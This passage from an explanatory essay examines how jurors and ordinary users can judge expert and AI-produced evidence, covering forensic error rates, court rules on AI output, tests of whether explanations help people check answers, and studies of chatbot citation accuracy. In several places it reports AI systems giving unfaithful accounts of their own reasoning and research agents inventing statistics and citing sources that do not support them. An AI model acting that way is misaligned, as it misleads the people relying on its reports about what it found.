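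Some courts treated past trials as tests of forensic methods. In *United States v. Havvard* (2000), a federal judge in Indiana wrote that fingerprint identification had been tested for about a century in trials where people's liberty or lives were at stake. But those trials could expose an examiner's mistake only if someone had another way to find out whose print it was. Usually nobody did, so a conviction based on a wrong match looked the same as one based on a correct match.

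DNA testing later provided a way to check some kinds of evidence. In 2002, FBI researchers reported on 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had been unable to tell apart under a microscope. DNA tests showed that 9 of the pairs, or 11%, came from different people. In 2015, the FBI said that its examiners had made scientifically invalid statements about hair in at least 90% of the trial transcripts reviewed by then.

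In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a council of scientists advising President Obama called for studies in which many examiners compare samples whose source the researchers already know. Such studies measure how often examiners are wrong without anyone having to understand how they decide. The council found two suitable studies of fingerprints. Allowing for chance, the false match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on the other.

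The false match rate greatly affects how much weight a juror should give a fingerprint match. Suppose the other evidence leaves 101 equally likely suspects, including the defendant, and an examiner who always recognises a true match says the fingerprint is the defendant's. The probability that the defendant left the print is about 75% if the false match rate is 1 in 306, but only about 15% if it is 1 in 18. An examiner who only declares a match gives jurors no way to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

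The council found only one suitable study of matching bullets or cartridge cases to a gun, and the false match rate in that study was about 1 in 66. It found no good evidence that examiners could reliably identify someone from a bite mark. The US Department of Justice disputed the council's standards in a 2021 statement and argued that other kinds of research can also establish a method's validity. Such research may show that guns leave distinctive marks, but it doesn't measure how often examiners misread them.

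### Teaching jurors or asking for their trust

In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller described courts as choosing between experts who educate jurors, so that jurors reach the conclusion themselves, and experts who ask jurors to defer to their opinion. Allen and Miller preferred education, because jurors who defer hand part of their decision to a witness.

An accountant can often educate a jury by following money from one account to another and showing the bank records. Jurors can check this explanation, and a few hours in court may be enough. Teaching them enough epidemiology to judge a reanalysis of 30 studies would take much longer. Education also carries a risk that Allen and Miller's distinction doesn't remove, because jurors may feel they have understood a lesson that was wrong. Meadow's multiplication, for example, was easy to follow but wrong.

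In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), Scott Brewer asked whether judges and jurors without scientific training can reasonably defer to experts. When two experts disagree, they can try to assess the science, look for contradictions, watch how the experts behave or compare their credentials. Brewer argued that assessing the science requires knowledge they lack, that two consistent accounts can still disagree, and that a confident manner is a poor guide to truth. Credentials look more promising, but both experts often have good ones, and it takes some expertise to know which matter.

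Brewer concluded that choosing between experts in this way is often arbitrary, and that a fair legal system owes people better reasons. He proposed that whoever has the authority to decide such a case should also understand the science. Specialist judges could meet this requirement, but they would take decisions away from ordinary jurors, and they may share the blind spots of their field.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman was less pessimistic in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

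- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- whether other experts agree
- what people who assess experts think of them, including through qualifications
- whether an expert has something to gain
- how often the expert has been right before

Goldman recognised that someone can be quick in an argument and still be wrong. He also pointed out that agreement among experts adds little if the others would have agreed whatever the truth was. For example, if ten followers believe everything their guru says, their agreement is no better evidence than the guru's word alone.

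In 2004, three fingerprint specialists working for the FBI wrongly concluded that a print connected with the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An independent examiner appointed by the court agreed. Spanish police identified the print as another man's, and the FBI withdrew its conclusion. The later experts knew what the first had decided, so the agreement of all four was weaker evidence than four separate opinions would have been.

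An expert's past results are harder to fake. Goldman gives the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A novice can't check the calculation but can look at the sky on the right day, and after several correct predictions has good reason to trust the next one. This doesn't help much when nobody discovers an expert's mistakes, as happened with forensic examiners. Studies that test examiners on problems with known answers create the track record they lacked.

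### Evidence produced by AI

Courts have begun to face these questions with AI. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court considered a claim that a trustee had cost a family trust money by keeping a property in the Bahamas too long. The expert who calculated the loss said he had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his figures. He couldn't remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answers.

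The judge asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and slightly more than $951,000. They differ by only about 0.3%, but at most one can be exact. By repeating the question, the judge showed that Copilot was unreliable to the dollar without knowing how it works. Someone with a spreadsheet could also have calculated the right figure from the fund's public price and dividend history.

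The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before using it, and that it should face a hearing under the Frye test. The expert's calculation had other serious problems, so the outcome didn't depend on the use of Copilot alone. General acceptance, the Frye standard, may be a poor test for chatbots, because millions of accountants could use one for routine work without showing that it adds up correctly.

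In federal courts, Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it may not apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. Judge Furman, who chairs the advisory committee on evidence rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. In 2025, the committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output offered without an expert.

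The proposal divided lawyers. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice feared a rule about "machine-generated" evidence would also cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others worried that only wealthy parties could afford the technical experts they would need. Some critics thought a rule would encourage people to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that law professor Andrea Roth replied that courts already allow this.

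In May 2026, the committee rewrote the proposal but did not send it out for another round of comments. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and would require notice to the other side. An expert would normally have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate.

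The draft's notes take a similar approach to AI that nobody can explain. A judge should usually exclude its output, but can admit it if the party offering it has an expert describe the AI's training and show that it is seldom wrong. The output can therefore be admitted without a faithful explanation if there is good evidence that it is accurate. Under the notes, judges should also ask whether the training data fit the people in the case and whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system. Asking these questions could have revealed that the pneumonia model did worse on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals.

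Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 still has no agreed definition of what it covers. At a committee meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, panelists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

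Whether the delay matters depends on how often parties offer AI evidence without an expert. Furman reports that a few commentators saw no problem yet, but many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

Ontario may act sooner. Its civil rules committee has proposed that parties disclose which AI system and prompts they used, and how developers trained the system, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). With a record of the prompts, the New York judge could have asked Copilot the expert's question instead of guessing at it.

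### Questioning an expert and questioning an AI

In its notes, the committee treats the inability to cross-examine AI as a disadvantage. A chatbot can answer questions, but it can't take an oath. Its account of its own reasoning may also be false, as the experiments with hints showed, so asking it why it reached a conclusion may produce another persuasive explanation.

An AI system can undergo other tests that no human witness could. A lawyer can ask it the same question a hundred times, or change one irrelevant fact, such as a defendant's name, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can also give it thousands of cases with known answers at little cost. Fingerprint examiners worked for about a century before anyone tested them this way on a large scale.

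The results may be harder to apply, though. A fingerprint examiner does one kind of task, so a study of fingerprint comparisons helps predict how accurate the next comparison will be. A chatbot's error rate on tax questions is a poor guide to its error rate on medical ones. Daubert's question about error rates would therefore be easier to answer for a facial recognition system than for a chatbot.

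Someone who uses a chatbot at home also has less protection than a juror, because no judge screens the answer and no opponent argues against it unless the user sets up a second AI to do so. But unlike jurors, who are told not to do their own research, the user can look up a source, ask a specialist or put off the decision. People often don't do these things, as Kim and colleagues' participants showed.

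Goldman's advice to look at past results also needs care when applied to AI. A human expert's knowledge changes gradually over a career, but a company can replace a chatbot's model overnight and keep the same name. Before relying on a validation study, a court would need to know whether the researchers tested the same version that produced the evidence.

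## How to test whether an explanation makes a conclusion checkable

A study on cases with known answers can measure how often an AI system is right. With a few changes, it can also measure whether the system's explanations help people check its answers. Four tests do this. In all of them, the readers must be like the people who will use the system, and the experimenter must decide beforehand how much time and which tools they get for checking, such as five minutes and a web browser.

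### Arguing for a wrong answer

In the opposite-answer test, the system argues as well as it can for the right answer to some questions and for a wrong answer to others. Readers decide whether to accept each answer without being told whether it is right. The explanations pass if readers accept most of the right answers and few of the wrong ones. The experimenter should decide how few before seeing any results, based on how much harm a mistake would do.

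Explanations will look better than they are if the system argues badly for wrong answers or doesn't argue for them at all, as sometimes happened with ChatGPT and GPT-5.2. The experimenter can get stronger arguments by asking for several and using the one that convinces the most people in a pilot. Passing the test still doesn't establish soundness, because a better argument for a wrong answer may exist.

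A chatbot user can roughly test an explanation by opening a new conversation and asking the chatbot to argue for the opposite answer. If the new argument seems just as good, the original one was no reason to become more confident. A weak argument is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may not have argued that side as well as it could.

### Planting an error

In the planted-error test, the experimenter takes a correct explanation and changes one step so that it leads to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a child who weighs 20 kg needs 10 mg of an invented drug per kilogram, or 200 mg. The syrup contains 40 mg per millilitre, so the dose is 5 ml. The altered version gives the syrup's strength as 20 mg per millilitre and the dose as 10 ml. Its arithmetic is correct, so only readers who check the bottle's label will find the error.

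Readers should also see unaltered explanations, because someone who objects to everything would catch every planted error. They should have to identify the faulty step, too. Suppose readers find the error in 80% of altered explanations and report an error in 10% of sound ones. When they find no error in an explanation, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which should raise confidence in its conclusion from 70% to about 91%.

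This calculation assumes that the AI's own errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, which may not be true. Experimenters can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and readers who expect errors probably look harder than usual. The test also misses omissions, because an AI that shows five favourable drug studies and hides fifteen others has not made a false step. To test for omissions, experimenters could remove an important piece of contrary evidence and see whether readers ask about it.

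### Taking the explanation away

The removal test compares three groups of readers. One sees only the AI's answer, one also sees the explanation, and one sees the answer with the raw evidence, such as the documents the AI used. The explanation passes if readers are better at telling correct answers from wrong ones with it than with the answer alone. If they do just as well with the raw evidence, the explanation may save them time, but it doesn't help them judge the answer any better than the evidence does.

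Knowing what readers thought before they saw the AI's answer helps show whether they relied on it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers measured reliance only when the advice differed from the person's first answer, because someone who already agrees with the AI may not be relying on it.

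The researchers compared ordinary advice with three variations. One added a reminder to verify the information, one highlighted words the model was unsure of, and one argued for an answer without stating it. On the LSAT questions, highlighting and unstated answers made people follow wrong advice less often, but people seemed to follow right advice less often too. The main measure was the rate at which people followed right advice divided by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. Only the reminder improved it on the LSAT questions, and none of the variations improved it for the jars.

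This ratio can be misleading. Someone who follows 10% of right advice and 2% of wrong advice scores 5, while someone who follows 90% and 30% scores 3. Yet the second person discriminates better, with a gap of 60 percentage points between the two rates, compared with 8 for the first. Reporting both rates avoids the problem.

An experiment can also miss a real difference if its groups are too small. To detect a 10-point difference in discrimination reliably, it needs roughly 800 judgements of right answers and 800 of wrong ones in each group. That means about 200 people per group judging eight answers each, which is eight times as many people as Palod and colleagues had in each group.

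### Timing the check

One test compares the time readers need to check an answer with the time similar people need to solve the problem unaided. Bo and colleagues made a similar comparison by dividing the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on their first attempt. People took significantly longer to deal with advice that didn't state its answer.

If a check fails, the reader still has to solve the problem. The average time is therefore:

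average time = c + (1 − p) × s

Checking an AI's answer saves time on average only if c is less than p × s, where c is the time to check, s is the time to solve the problem, and p is the chance that the answer passes. Suppose a problem takes 20 minutes to solve and 80% of the AI's answers pass. Any check that takes less than 16 minutes then saves time. A five-minute check reduces the average to nine minutes, including the time spent solving the problem when an answer fails. If only 10% of the answers pass, the check must take less than two minutes to save time.

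An explanation can pass this test even if it is incomplete. Fok and Weld argue that a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze could still reduce the effort of checking enough to be useful.

Short times can also mean that readers aren't checking. Si and colleagues' participants were much faster with an explanation than with Wikipedia passages, but they also followed more of ChatGPT's wrong answers. Times are therefore comparable only when readers are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

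### When better scores hide worse judgement

Companies often use easier measures, such as how much people trust an explanation or how accurate they are with the AI's help. In the invented figures below, trust and accuracy both rise while people get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers see 1,000 answers, 900 of them right.

| Measure | Answer alone | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
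| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Right answers accepted | 630 of 900 (70%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 100 (30%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 15 points |
| Answers judged correctly | 70% | 87.5% |

Accuracy rises because the explanation makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and most of the answers are right. People who accepted every answer without reading it would reach 90%. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy from 70% to 57.5%. It would leave accuracy unchanged if the AI were right two-thirds of the time.

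The explanation may still be worth having. It leads people to accept 225 more right answers and 50 more wrong ones, so it does more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. But it hasn't made the answers easier to check, which an experimenter who measured only trust, satisfaction and accuracy would miss.

Ratings of an explanation's helpfulness have the same weakness. Palod and colleagues' participants found one-sided cases helpful much more often than reasoning traces, but judged slightly fewer answers correctly with them. People who found a trace unhelpful were right more often (66.7%) than people who found one helpful (55.8%). With one-sided cases and arguments on both sides, people who found the explanation helpful were right more often. The groups were small, but these ratings look like an unreliable guide to which explanations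 help people judge answers correctly.

### Following an AI too often, or on the wrong questions

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. This definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. If a person using an AI does worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But if most of their mistakes come from accepting its wrong answers, they also seem to rely on it too much.

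*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from which of its answers they follow. It defines reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when its answer differs from their own first answer. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, and always makes the best choice between them.

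Suppose a reader and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. Fifty of the questions are about history, and the AI is right on 45 of them. The other 50 are about last week's news, and the AI is right on only 15.

| How the reader chooses | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 40 |
| Always follows the AI | 60 |
| Follows the AI on history and never on news | 80 |
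| Follows the AI on all 50 history questions and 10 news questions | 76 |
| Follows the AI on 40 history questions and 20 news questions | 64 |

The last row is what this reader actually does. They follow the AI 60 times, when 50 would be best. Guo and colleagues split the resulting loss into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R0)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R0)

The symbols have these meanings:

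- R0 is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall, here 60.
- R is the best possible score, here 80.
- Rm is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as this reader does, here 76.
- B is the reader's actual score, here 64.

The reliance loss is 4/20, or 0.2, and the discrimination loss is 12/20, or 0.6. A general warning to trust the AI less could recover at most 4 right answers, while learning that the AI is bad at recent news would recover all 16. Discrimination can also be measured as a difference in acceptance rates, but discrimination loss measures how much the reader's mistakes reduce their accuracy.

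Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment. People relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, with or without explanations. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis suggests that explanations should help people see which of the AI's answers are wrong, rather than raise or lower their overall trust in it.

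The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because the main analysis set the best possible score too high. Each question was nearly unique, so the analysis treated the ideal decision-maker as knowing how each one had turned out. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious analysis, which grouped similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

Their ideal decision-maker also gains nothing from explanations, because that person already draws every possible inference from the case and the AI's answer. This assumption is reasonable for highlighted words, but it leaves out the effort a certificate saves real people, who could in principle factorise 8,633 themselves.

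### Judging a decision by its outcome

A reader who accepts a wrong answer may still have made a sensible decision. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge whether a person relied on an AI appropriately. Outcome-graded judgments count reliance as appropriate only when the AI's answer turns out to be right, while strategy-graded judgments count it as appropriate whenever the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

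They object to grading by outcome for two reasons. First, it judges a decision by a result that isn't known until later, so a patient who sees the best doctor in the world and has bad luck is judged to have chosen wrongly. Second, it can give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, and an AI predicts that both will repay. If only one does, following the AI counts as appropriate for that applicant and inappropriate for the other, although the lender had no way to tell them apart.

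Perfect outcome-graded reliance, which means accepting all of an AI's right answers and rejecting all its wrong ones, doesn't guarantee good results either. Their image-sorting AI is right 10% of the time and always reveals its mistakes. Someone who is right half the time alone would reach only 55% accuracy with its help, because they would still have to sort the other 90% of the images themselves.

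Strategy-graded reliance is a fairer way to judge a person, but it is harder to measure because it depends on what the person could have known. The four tests count outcomes, which is still useful for comparing explanations because luck tends to even out over many answers. They show whether an explanation gave readers information they could use to judge the answer, but not whether any one reader was foolish.

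### Questions for a single explanation

Most people have one explanation in front of them and no experiment. They can ask three questions about it:

- What would I see if this were false?
- Which step could I check myself?
- What must I take on trust?

Suppose a chatbot claims to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards, and offers the first ten values as evidence. All ten are prime, but the claim is false. The formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the result is 41 × 41. A reader can check any single value but not all of them, so they should look for the step that covers the untested values. If the proof is in Lean, Lean's kernel can check the steps, but the reader still has to trust that the formal statement matches the claim.

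A medical recommendation is harder to check. Suppose a chatbot recommends an antibiotic for a sore throat because the patient has a fever and swollen glands. Viruses can cause the same symptoms, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, so the chatbot could give the same explanation if the recommendation were wrong. Recovery wouldn't show that the recommendation was right either, because most sore throats get better within about a week without treatment. The patient can check the drug's leaflet against their allergies and other medicines, and a throat swab can test for bacteria that cause sore throats. The patient still has to trust that the swab is accurate and that nobody has overlooked a more serious illness.

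The outcome of a single forecast may reveal little about whether the stated probability was right. Suppose an AI gives an 80% chance that a ferry will sail tomorrow because the wind will drop. The reader can check the wind forecast, but has to trust the AI's judgement of how much the wind matters. If the ferry sails, the true chance could still have been only 50%. A hundred such forecasts would reveal more, since the ferry should sail about 80 times if the forecasts are right and about 50 times if the true chance is 50%. But if the ferry sails on 80% of all days, an AI that always gives an 80% chance, whatever the weather, will also have a good record.

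### Whether citations support the claims

A factual claim with a citation looks easier to check than any of these. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), links and citations have become common in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The reader can open the source and see whether it supports the claim, but still has to trust that the source is right and that the AI hasn't left out conflicting sources.

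A working link does not show that a source supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that almost all the papers they cited existed. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. An AI model made these judgements, and with a second model as judge, the share of wrong papers was 10.6%. Most of the citations came from DeepSeek-V4, so the percentages mainly describe that model.

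Similar problems affect "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three leading open-source systems. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had citations that supported them in reports by Nvidia's AI-Q, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

An unsupported sentence may still be true. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were claims that its material didn't support, while most of the others had missing or incomplete citations. TrajectoryKit made worse errors, often inventing a precise statistic and citing a source that didn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of quality, so no one could have detected these errors from that score.

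Some unsupported sentences are easy to prevent. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's main agent not to use information without citations, the share of supported sentences in a larger sample rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, with no loss of quality.

Commercial systems had similar problems in 2025. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that citation accuracy in the systems' deep research modes ranged from 40% to 80%. In Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. An AI judge decided what counted as support, and its decisions matched people's only moderately well (a correlation of 0.62), so the exact figures are doubtful. The systems have also changed since then.

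### Whether readers open them

Readers rarely find these problems because they rarely check the sources. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked a source inside Google's AI summaries about 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. Many searches are for things that don't need checking, and searches that produce summaries may differ from the rest, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap.

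People may not check references much more when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on at most about 12% of any system's references, but mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The study is too small to give a precise rate, but its results are consistent with those of the larger studies.

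Citations can increase trust in an answer even when they don't help anyone check it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have noticed that the citations were irrelevant, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

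People may spend more time on an answer without noticing its flaws. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people spent longer on their first search task when the answer came with references, but it found no evidence that they noticed when those references were invalid.

A reader can learn a lot by opening a few citations. If 40% of an answer's citations don't support their claims, opening three at random gives a 78% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only 10% fail, the chance is 27%. Readers who care about one claim should open its citation, because checking the others reveals little about it.

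### Relying on the record

Some conclusions will fail all these tests, and the reader may still have to decide what to do. The remaining evidence is the system's measured record on similar cases, which is also needed to answer *Daubert*'s question about error rates.

Fok and Weld accept that an AI's good track record can justify following it, even when the user knows nothing about the case at hand. Always following the AI can't produce complementary performance, because the user then does only as well as the AI. A more detailed record can help people do better, still without an explanation of the individual answer. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. Similarly, if an AI rarely raises false alarms but often misses problems, its user can accept the alarms and look closely at everything it doesn't flag.

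Some evidence suggests that showing people an AI's accuracy record can help more than showing them an explanation. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that people who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw highlighted words. This is slightly odd, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review. Seeing the figure may have stopped people from overruling the AI for poor reasons.

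A system's record of past answers is useful only if it covers the same version of the system and questions of the same kind and difficulty, and if someone independently checked which answers were right. The record also has to be long enough, because even 30 right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

A persuasive explanation should hardly change what the reader concludes from the system's track record. Suppose, as in the invented example, that a system has been right on 60% of similar cases, and its explanations convince readers of 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A reader who finds an explanation convincing should be about 64% confident that the answer is right. If they feel 95% confident, they are relying on the explanation instead of the record. If nobody has measured the record, the reader should treat the answer as a suggestion to investigate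 and prefer steps they can undo.
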